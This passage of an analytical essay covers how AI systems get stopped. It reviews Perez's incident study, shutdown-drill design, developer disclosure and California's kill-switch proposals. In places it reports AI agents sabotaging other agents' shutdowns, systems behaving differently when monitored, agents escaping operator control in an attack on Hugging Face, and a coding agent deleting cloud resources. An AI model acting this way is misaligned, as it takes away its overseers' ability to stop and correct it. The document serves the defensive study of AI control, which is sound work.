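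Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is done as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a shopping mall ran over a small child, who suffered a scrape and minor bruising. The robot resumed its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez recorded no stop, because nobody interrupted the harm while it was happening.

This rule seems hard to apply consistently. Perez does count Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, although it came after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He also counts an Australian court's ruling against an automated system that had already sent hundreds of thousands of false debt notices. These stops may have prevented further harm, but so may the mall's decision, and they came too late for the people already affected. The share of incidents with a "stop" in this study therefore overstates how often anyone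 stopped a system before the point of no return.

### What stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
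| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, acting in real time | 32 |

Only 13 per cent of the stops were built-in cut-offs, the closest thing in the table to a "kill switch". Institutions carried out the rest. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. In 2021, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars.

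The table records who or what brought about the stop, so its figures do not show that technical mechanisms are unimportant. Most institutional stops will have needed a working mechanism too. Microsoft needed some technical means of taking Tay offline, and a court order to halt a system is useless if the company cannot carry it out.

### Unused and missing stops

Perez found that a stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, and possible but absent in the other 632. In the AI Incident Database, a developer describes watching a coding agent announce that it would run a command to delete a project's cloud resources. The developer did not stop it because the agent's explanation sounded logical.

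Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle, but he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology. For instance, he classed a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, as one where a stop was possible but absent, although the car would have needed hazard-detection technology that did not yet exist.

The crash is an example of a technical gap, which Perez found in 126 of the 632 incidents. The other 506 involved legal gaps, in which the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or require their use.

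Perez's main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions, although researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Perez argues that no institution was set up to review, suspend or withdraw it. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and allowed its use at sentencing, with cautions. If the court could have forbidden that use, a way to stop it was available and the court declined to take it. As in this case, it is often unclear whether people had no way to stop a system or had one and didn't use it.

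### Where the gap is technical

Legal gaps made up 80 per cent of the 632 cases, but the proportion reversed for physical harms and agentic systems. Perez counts self-driving cars and software agents as agentic, but not automatic emergency braking, which only reacts to the immediate situation.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
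| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Informational, economic and societal harms | 493 | 75 | 87% |
| Physical harms | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Agentic systems that caused physical harm | 2 | 22 | 8% |

The overall figure hides this reversal because physical harms are only 64 of the 632 cases. It is a weighted average of the two kinds of harm:

(64/632) × 20% + (568/632) × 87% ≈ 80%

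The overall share would have been lower if the database had contained more car crashes and fewer deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), even if the share within each group had stayed the same.

A court order will often be enough to make a company withdraw software that scores defendants. A car about to hit a cyclist has to detect her and brake within seconds, which no official can do for it. The reversal is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. The groups are also quite mixed, since 18 of the 51 technical gaps involving physical harm concerned chatbots and similar systems, which may need very different safeguards from a car.

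The overall figure can therefore mislead when the press reports it alone. In an article about California's plan for an emergency "kill switch" for the most capable AI models, the Indian newspaper Financial Express reported that the missing element was legal in four out of five cases. A reader could conclude that the switch for such systems already exists and legislators need only decide who may press it. For the agentic systems in Perez's data, the gap was technical in six out of seven cases. The newspaper used the September version of the paper, before Perez added this breakdown in October.

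Of the 1,213 incidents, 632 (52 per cent) had no usable stop. Financial Express put that share at roughly 80 per cent, but its figure also includes 340 incidents in which somebody could have used a stop and nobody did.

### Why agentic systems were stopped more often

Stops were more common in incidents involving agentic systems, even though these systems were harder to equip with a stop. The system was stopped in 32 per cent of the 120 agentic incidents, compared with 23 per cent of the 210 involving systems that assist a human decision and 18 per cent of the 883 involving non-agentic tools.

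Perez checked whether differences in the type of harm could explain the higher stop rate for agentic systems. Among incidents with the same type of harm, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. At the same level of autonomy, physical harms were about half as likely to be stopped as economic ones. Since two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, this would have lowered the stop rate for agentic systems.

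Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that these machines may pose greater risks, but says his evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Another likely explanation is that many of these machines are vehicles. A robotaxi company can recall its fleet, and a regulator can suspend its permit. By contrast, a deepfake may come from an anonymous person, and anyone can copy the finished file, so there may be no running system left to stop. If this explains the difference, the high rate would not apply to a software agent that an unknown person runs on rented servers.

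In Perez's counts, when nothing stopped an agentic system, an unused stop was more common than a missing one. This is the opposite of the pattern in the whole set, though he does not emphasise it. The system was stopped in 38 of the 120 agentic incidents. Another 30 had a technical gap and 5 had a legal gap. In the remaining 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. Better technology would help with the technical gaps, but the staff and owners of these systems also need to use the stops they already have.

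### How reliable the classifications are

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of the retained incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. If two people each answered "no stop" for most incidents without reading them, they would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

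κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement. For feasibility it was only 0.32.

Kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, kappa for what stopped the system had risen to 0.77 in earlier trials of the rules, so the rules worked less well on the full set than those trials suggested. The feasibility figure is more worrying, because the division between unused and missing stops depends on feasibility. There is no measure of agreement for the division between legal and technical gaps, since Perez recorded that division only after resolving the disagreements.

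Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez audited 24 cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification in five. He chose difficult and high-stakes cases, so the error rate in the whole set is probably lower than five in 24, but nobody knows how much lower.

The most robust finding is that most incidents had no stop. Perez recalculated the share using only the 677 incidents that both models classified the same way, and 83 per cent had no stop. When he instead settled the contested cases in favour of his argument, the share in the full set rose from 80 to 86 per cent.

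### Reclassifying the deepfakes

Perez's rules classify harms from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps because, in his view, the main things missing are a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. The United States has partly filled this gap with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

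Many of these cases could also be classed as technical, because no reliable method exists for screening out such content before publication. This limit is acknowledged in Perez's own rules. Others look like cases where a stop was available but not used, since a platform can usually delete a fake without anyone's permission. When xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images, by one estimate 6,700 an hour, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, according to TIME. After the outcry, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing. One could argue that the law should have required these measures earlier, that xAI still had to build the filter, or that xAI could have switched the feature off at any time.

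The choice affects many cases. Claude cited the deepfake rule as a reason in 331 of the 506 legal gaps and Codex in 322, and both cited it in 249. At least one of them therefore cited it in

331 + 322 − 249 = 404

cases. Perez also used a version of the rule to settle 78 of the 506 cases when the models disagreed. The table shows how the result changes under different treatments.

| Treatment | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
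|---|---|---|---|
| Perez's classification | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Class the 78 settled cases as technical | 428 | 204 | 68% |
| Leave out the 249 cases where both models cited the rule | 257 | 126 | 67% |
| Leave out the 404 cases where either model cited it | 102 | 126 | 45% |
| Class the 249 cases as technical | 257 | 375 | 41% |
| Class the 404 cases as technical | 102 | 530 | 16% |

Perez calculated the 68 per cent figure himself. An earlier version of his paper, which left out 236 content cases, gave about the same share. The lower figures are more extreme. Perez identified the cases by searching the models' explanations for particular words, but a model that mentioned the rule might have reached the same answer without it. The claim that missing stops are mostly a legal problem depends on how deepfakes are classified, as Perez acknowledges in the October version.

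The hypothesis that stops are more often missing than unused is also fragile, because it fails if more than 146 of the 632 stops counted as missing were available but unused. Moving all 249 deepfake cases from missing to unused, for example, would give 589 unused stops and 383 missing ones.

Deepfakes may also partly explain the higher stop rate for agentic systems. If all 249 cases involved non-agentic tools, leaving them out would raise the stop rate for those tools from 18 to 24 per cent. Leaving out all 404 would raise it to 32 per cent, the same as for agentic systems. This calculation exaggerates the effect because it removes only deepfakes that nobody stopped.

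Two findings hold under all these changes. Without the 404 cases, 568 of the remaining 809 incidents (70 per cent) still had no stop. The gaps for agentic systems and physical harms also remain mostly technical, because reclassifying a deepfake can only reduce the number of legal gaps.

### What the database leaves out

The database mostly records things that went wrong, so a harm that somebody quietly prevented is unlikely to appear in it. Suppose that 1,000 AI systems become dangerous and their operators stop 700 of them in time. If the database records 5 per cent of those 700 cases and half of the other 300, it will contain 35 incidents with a stop and 150 without one. Incidents without a stop would then make up 81 per cent of the database, although they were only 30 per cent of all cases. The database does include some near harms, but nobody knows what proportion of them it records.

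This bias probably affects built-in cut-offs most. If a cut-off halts a machine before it touches anyone, journalists may have nothing to report, whereas a court order or a company's withdrawal of a famous chatbot is news. Built-in cut-offs may well account for much more than 13 per cent of all successful stops.

The mix of incidents also depends on where the editors look. In a roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) describes a search for earlier incidents in Kosovo that had received little attention abroad. It warns against using its categories to measure how often each harm occurs. Half of the incidents Perez studied date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes are easier to discover than a faulty calculation inside a company.

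Perez's study came out only weeks ago, and nobody seems to have published a reply to it or repeated it. The closest comparison is *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also draws lessons from incidents but does not count stops. CSET warns that measures aimed only at AI models could miss harms caused by how organisations use a system and by failures of human oversight. This fits Perez's finding that institutions brought about most of the recorded stops. CSET also found that many harms involved single-purpose systems, and that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities.

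The incidents are a poor guide to how often advanced agents will resist being stopped. Perez found only two cases of apparent resistance. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, Grok began raising a political topic in unrelated answers in 2025, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. Neither clearly shows a system trying to avoid a stop. The car may have driven off because its software did not recognise that the officer wanted it to stay. The May 2026 copy of the database also predates the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious known case of AI agents escaping their operator's control.

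## How to test whether a stop works

Unless a company tests its procedure for stopping an AI agent, it will discover faults in the procedure only when it has to stop the agent. If an agent that pays suppliers breaks down, the suppliers complain and staff soon find out. But nothing alerts staff if somebody changes the bank password without telling the night administrator, or if the emergency list still gives the phone number of a director who left in March.

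### Failure on demand

Safety engineers have the same problem with a chemical plant's emergency valves, which may not move for years. A valve that has rusted open looks just like one that works. Engineers therefore estimate the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the mechanism will not work when somebody needs it:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody would notice without a test, and T is the time between tests. Just after a test, the mechanism works. The chance that it has since failed grows steadily and is about λT just before the next test. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the average is half of that.

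Suppose such a failure happens once in ten years, so λ is 0.1 a year. Yearly testing gives 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or one failure in 20 emergencies. Monthly testing gives 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.004, or one in 240, because the staff find a rusted valve sooner, even though the valve rusts just as often.

The approximation assumes that:

- failures occur at a constant rate, and λT is small;
- every test finds every fault, and staff repair it at once;
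- testing never leaves the mechanism disabled;
- emergencies come at times unrelated to the failures.

Small departures from these assumptions can outweigh the benefit of frequent testing. Suppose a monthly test finds only 80 per cent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the system after five years. The probability of failure is then

0.8 × (0.1 × 1/12) / 2 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 5) / 2 ≈ 0.053

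which is slightly worse than a perfect test once a year. If technicians also forget to reconnect the mechanism after one test in 200, that adds another 0.005, however often they test.

The assumptions are weaker still for software, because a software stop usually breaks when somebody changes something, not through wear. If a company updates its agent program every week and each update has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the stop, the chance that the stop is broken after a year without tests is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent. The company should therefore test after every update, and also at regular intervals because other companies make changes too. For example, a bank may change how customers revoke credentials. Failures and emergencies may also be related, since an intruder who has disabled a stop will probably attack soon afterwards.

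An AI system might also behave differently during a test. Financial Express mentions a Computerworld report on research suggesting that some systems do so when they know they are being monitored. This evidence is second-hand, but if a system can tell a drill from an emergency, even many successful drills may be weak evidence that the stop will work in an emergency. A stop that works by revoking a credential, and runs on a machine the agent cannot change, is easier to test because its success depends less on how the agent behaves.

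### A full drill

A test of the mechanism alone would not reveal that the director's phone number is out of date. A full drill also tests the people, and between them its steps cover all five conditions for stoppability: effect, reach, authority, evidence and timing. For the payment agent, a drill could run as follows:

1. **Choose a harm and its point of no return.** The company chooses duplicate payments, which settle after 30 minutes. It sets up a dummy supplier whose bank account it owns, so it loses no money if the stop fails. This step sets the deadline for the timing condition.
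2. **Start the clock without warning the responders.** At an hour picked at random, the organiser has the agent begin paying the dummy supplier twice. Whether anyone notices is a test of evidence.
3. **Record who notices and who authorises.** An observer writes down when an alert reached someone, when that person judged it to be serious, whom they called, and who gave the order. This tests evidence and authority.
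4. **Apply the halt.** The responder uses the real mechanism from wherever they happen to be, with the credentials they have. This tests reach.
5. **Confirm the halt at every stopping site.** Someone other than the responder checks the model account, the tool connections, the servers and any other copies of the program. This tests effect. The clock stops only when the check is complete, so it also tests timing.
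6. **List the remaining effects.** The staff look for pending payments, scheduled runs, sent emails and changed records. This is a further test of effect and timing, because a duplicate payment may still be about to settle.
7. **Decide who may restart the system, and on what evidence.** This tests none of the five conditions directly, but a careless restart can undo a successful stop.

The organiser needs a way to call off the drill if a real emergency begins. Responders should treat every alarm as real, because someone who suspects a drill may respond slowly to a real emergency.

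A company that has never tried this could start with a smaller test. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes that an employee ask a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor. The employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, delegated tasks have ended, and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof. This is a good test of whether a stop takes effect, but it starts with an authorised employee who has already decided to stop the agent, so it would not have exposed the problem at the company where the clerk noticed the duplicates while the administrator was asleep.

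The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the three US agencies' guidance of 16 October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, which includes useful criteria for a restart. The guidance says that before restarting agents, operators should check that their monitoring, logs, shutdown mechanisms and limits on outside connections all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. It also calls for a shutdown policy that covers failures of the monitors, which a drill could test by switching off the usual alerts. The guidance is voluntary, and an organisation's own leaders decide whether they are satisfied.

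### Drills with several agents

Homeland Security News Wire uses the term "stand-down drill" for a test of whether agents have stopped after being told to. It argues that organisations must run the drill with the agents working as a team. Its example is the attack on Hugging Face, where stopping one agent in a test would have revealed little about whether 700 could be stopped. The article also says organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop.

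Some experimental evidence supports testing agents together. In September 2026 Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested whether 17 AI models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. According to Financial Express, the models did so in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent in control experiments. Explicitly instructing the models not to interfere reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it. The experiments took place in controlled environments, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents would interfere in ordinary use.

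Sabotage was also more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse. This complicates drills, because a drill normally ends with the agents running again. Agents that accept a five-minute pause might interfere with a permanent shutdown. An organisation can test permanent shutdown on agents it is about to retire.

Delegation can make a stop fail even without sabotage. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen shows that the order was received, but an agent to which the system delegated some of its work keeps changing shipments through a separate service. The article proposes that defence programmes show, under stress, that they can revoke authority from every delegated process, confirm this from independent records, and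 carry on their essential work without the AI. The last requirement would also test the fallback, which a drill of a few minutes may never use.

### What developers disclose

A customer choosing an agent often cannot find out whether it has a suitable stop. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that could work autonomously had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A customer there who suspects a problem with one agent has to halt all the others too, which is a strong reason to hesitate.

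Some form of monitoring was common, but its detail varied widely. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions, while 12 either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues found evidence of outside testing for three agents and no information about it for 23.

These figures come from public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents, so an agent may have an undocumented stop or a documented one that doesn't work. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some of the products will have changed since then.

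The *Responsible AI Standard*, an internal rulebook that Microsoft (2022) made public, requires teams to describe how they would roll a system back to an earlier version if an unknown failure came to light. They must also document how long this could take "across all endpoints", which are the points through which users and other software connect to the system. They must do the same for turning off a feature, which is closer to a stop. Covering all endpoints is sensible because a company that turns off a feature in its main data centre within a minute may still be running it elsewhere an hour later.

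A team could meet the requirement with an estimate that nobody has tested, and the Standard does not require teams to publish the figure, although it does require them to publish some information about fairness. The requirement may also be out of date, because Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* reports that the company has since re-engineered the Standard.

It is unclear whether any AI developer has published a stopping time measured in a drill, but some times are available from real incidents. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that ten days passed between the alert of 19 July and the shutdown of another version of the model that staff had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster. According to Eurasia Review, it detected unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, and ended the runs and isolated the machines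 within an hour. But the institute is not a developer, and the hour doesn't include the time before detection.

For a published shutdown time to be useful, the company would need to state the harm, the time of day, when timing began and how it confirmed the stop. Without these details, "We can shut down in five minutes" could mean that an engineer already at the right screen needs five minutes to carry out the shutdown.

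### The cost of live drills

In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, suggests regular "fire drills", such as a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. The group compares these drills to the hourly test messages on the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

A simultaneous shutdown would reveal dependencies that smaller drills miss. For example, a hospital might learn that its backup AI service relies on the same model as its main one. But a drill on a known date would barely test whether anyone notices a danger, and a program that restarts itself after ten minutes would pass. The disruption could also last much longer than ten minutes a year because a shutdown, unlike a test message on a hotline, interrupts work, which some customers would need hours to repair.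 Starting with one service at a time would be wiser.

For an individual company, the best interval between drills depends on what a drill costs and what a failed stop would cost. Suppose each drill costs £2,000 in staff time and disruption, the company has a real emergency every two years, and a failed stop would cost £1 million. With one hidden failure in ten years, and assuming that each drill finds any fault, the yearly costs are:

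| Time between drills | Cost of drills | Expected loss from failed stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £2,000 | £25,000 | £27,000 |
| Three months | £8,000 | £6,250 | £14,250 |
| One month | £24,000 | £2,083 | £26,083 |

Drilling every month costs about as much overall as drilling once a year, and drilling every three months costs little more than half as much as either. In general, the cheapest interval is

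T = √(2c / (λdL))

where c is the cost of a drill, d is the number of emergencies a year, and L is the loss if the stop fails. In this example, T is about 0.28 years, or three and a half months. If a failed stop would cost £100 million instead, the company should run a drill every ten days. It would then make sense to automate most of the testing, for instance by having software revoke a spare credential every night and check that it no longer works.

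Some live drills are too dangerous, such as halting the system that controls a patient's blood pressure drug to see whether the nurse arrives in time. The hospital can instead halt a copy of the system connected to a dummy pump, and still call the real nurse at a random hour. The copy may have different credentials and fewer connections than the live system, so the hospital also has to check the live system's credentials and connections.

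### Testing only the easy case

Most organisations will be tempted to hold the drill on a quiet weekday, with the best engineer present and a single agent that has just started its task. Such a drill will miss some faults however often they repeat it, just as the company's repeated tests in the earlier example never found 20 per cent of the faults.

SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, suggests harder questions, such as whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday, how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did this "for real rather than on paper". A discussion around a table costs almost nothing and can show that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a system, but it cannot reveal an expired password.

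The organiser should therefore vary the conditions. Some drills should take place at night, when the usual administrator is on holiday, or when the agent is halfway through a large batch of payments. Others should begin with an ambiguous sign of danger, since staff are more likely to explain away a few odd network scans than an obvious theft. The organiser should also pick the hour at random, so that managers can't choose a convenient one.

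Even varied drills provide limited statistical evidence. If a stop works in all of 12 monthly drills, its failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, because a stop that fails that often would pass all 12 about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, the company would need 59 successes in a row. That would take almost five years of monthly drills, and the company would probably change the system during that time. Drills are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that none remain.

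### Who checks, and who sees the results

A company that designs and marks its own shutdown drill has good reasons to make it easy. California has been considering outside checks. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the governor's order of 18 September asked for recommendations on a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not require companies to install one.

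In November, the state recommended requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed verification organisations would turn state standards into test procedures and keep assessing the developers, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The state's emergency services office would also investigate after each shutdown the state ordered and update its safety guidance, which would let other companies learn from a real stop. None of this is binding yet. By 26 November, the administration had drafted legislation that the governor wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

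Ongoing verification is better than a single inspection, because the next update may break the stop. But a demonstration could still consist of shutting down one model at a prearranged time in front of an invited visitor. A verifier would learn more by choosing which harm to test for and when to run the test.

The verifier must also be willing to report a failure. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. One possibility in the recommendations is for state officials to assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. This would remove much of the pressure, but officials would need to know which auditors are competent.

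Customers have a strong interest in the results, since they may have to rely on the stop. But an attacker could learn from a full report that the night shift takes 40 minutes to respond, or which server the halt missed. An agent that can read the company's files might also find the plan for the next drill, so the company should store that plan where the agent can't read it.

Under California's proposal, verifiers would give state regulators unredacted findings. For everyone else, a company could publish a short summary of the harm tested, the time to stop and whether this met the deadline. It could withhold the details of any fault until the fault is repaired. Some faults take years to repair, so the regulator should be able to set a date for publishing those details.

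Penalties also affect how honestly companies run and report drills. If a company pays a fine whenever a drill fails, it will look for drills that cannot fail. A regulator would learn more by penalising companies that skip drills, hide the results or leave known faults unrepaired. When a company finds a failure and reports it promptly, the regulator would respond with another test rather than a fine.
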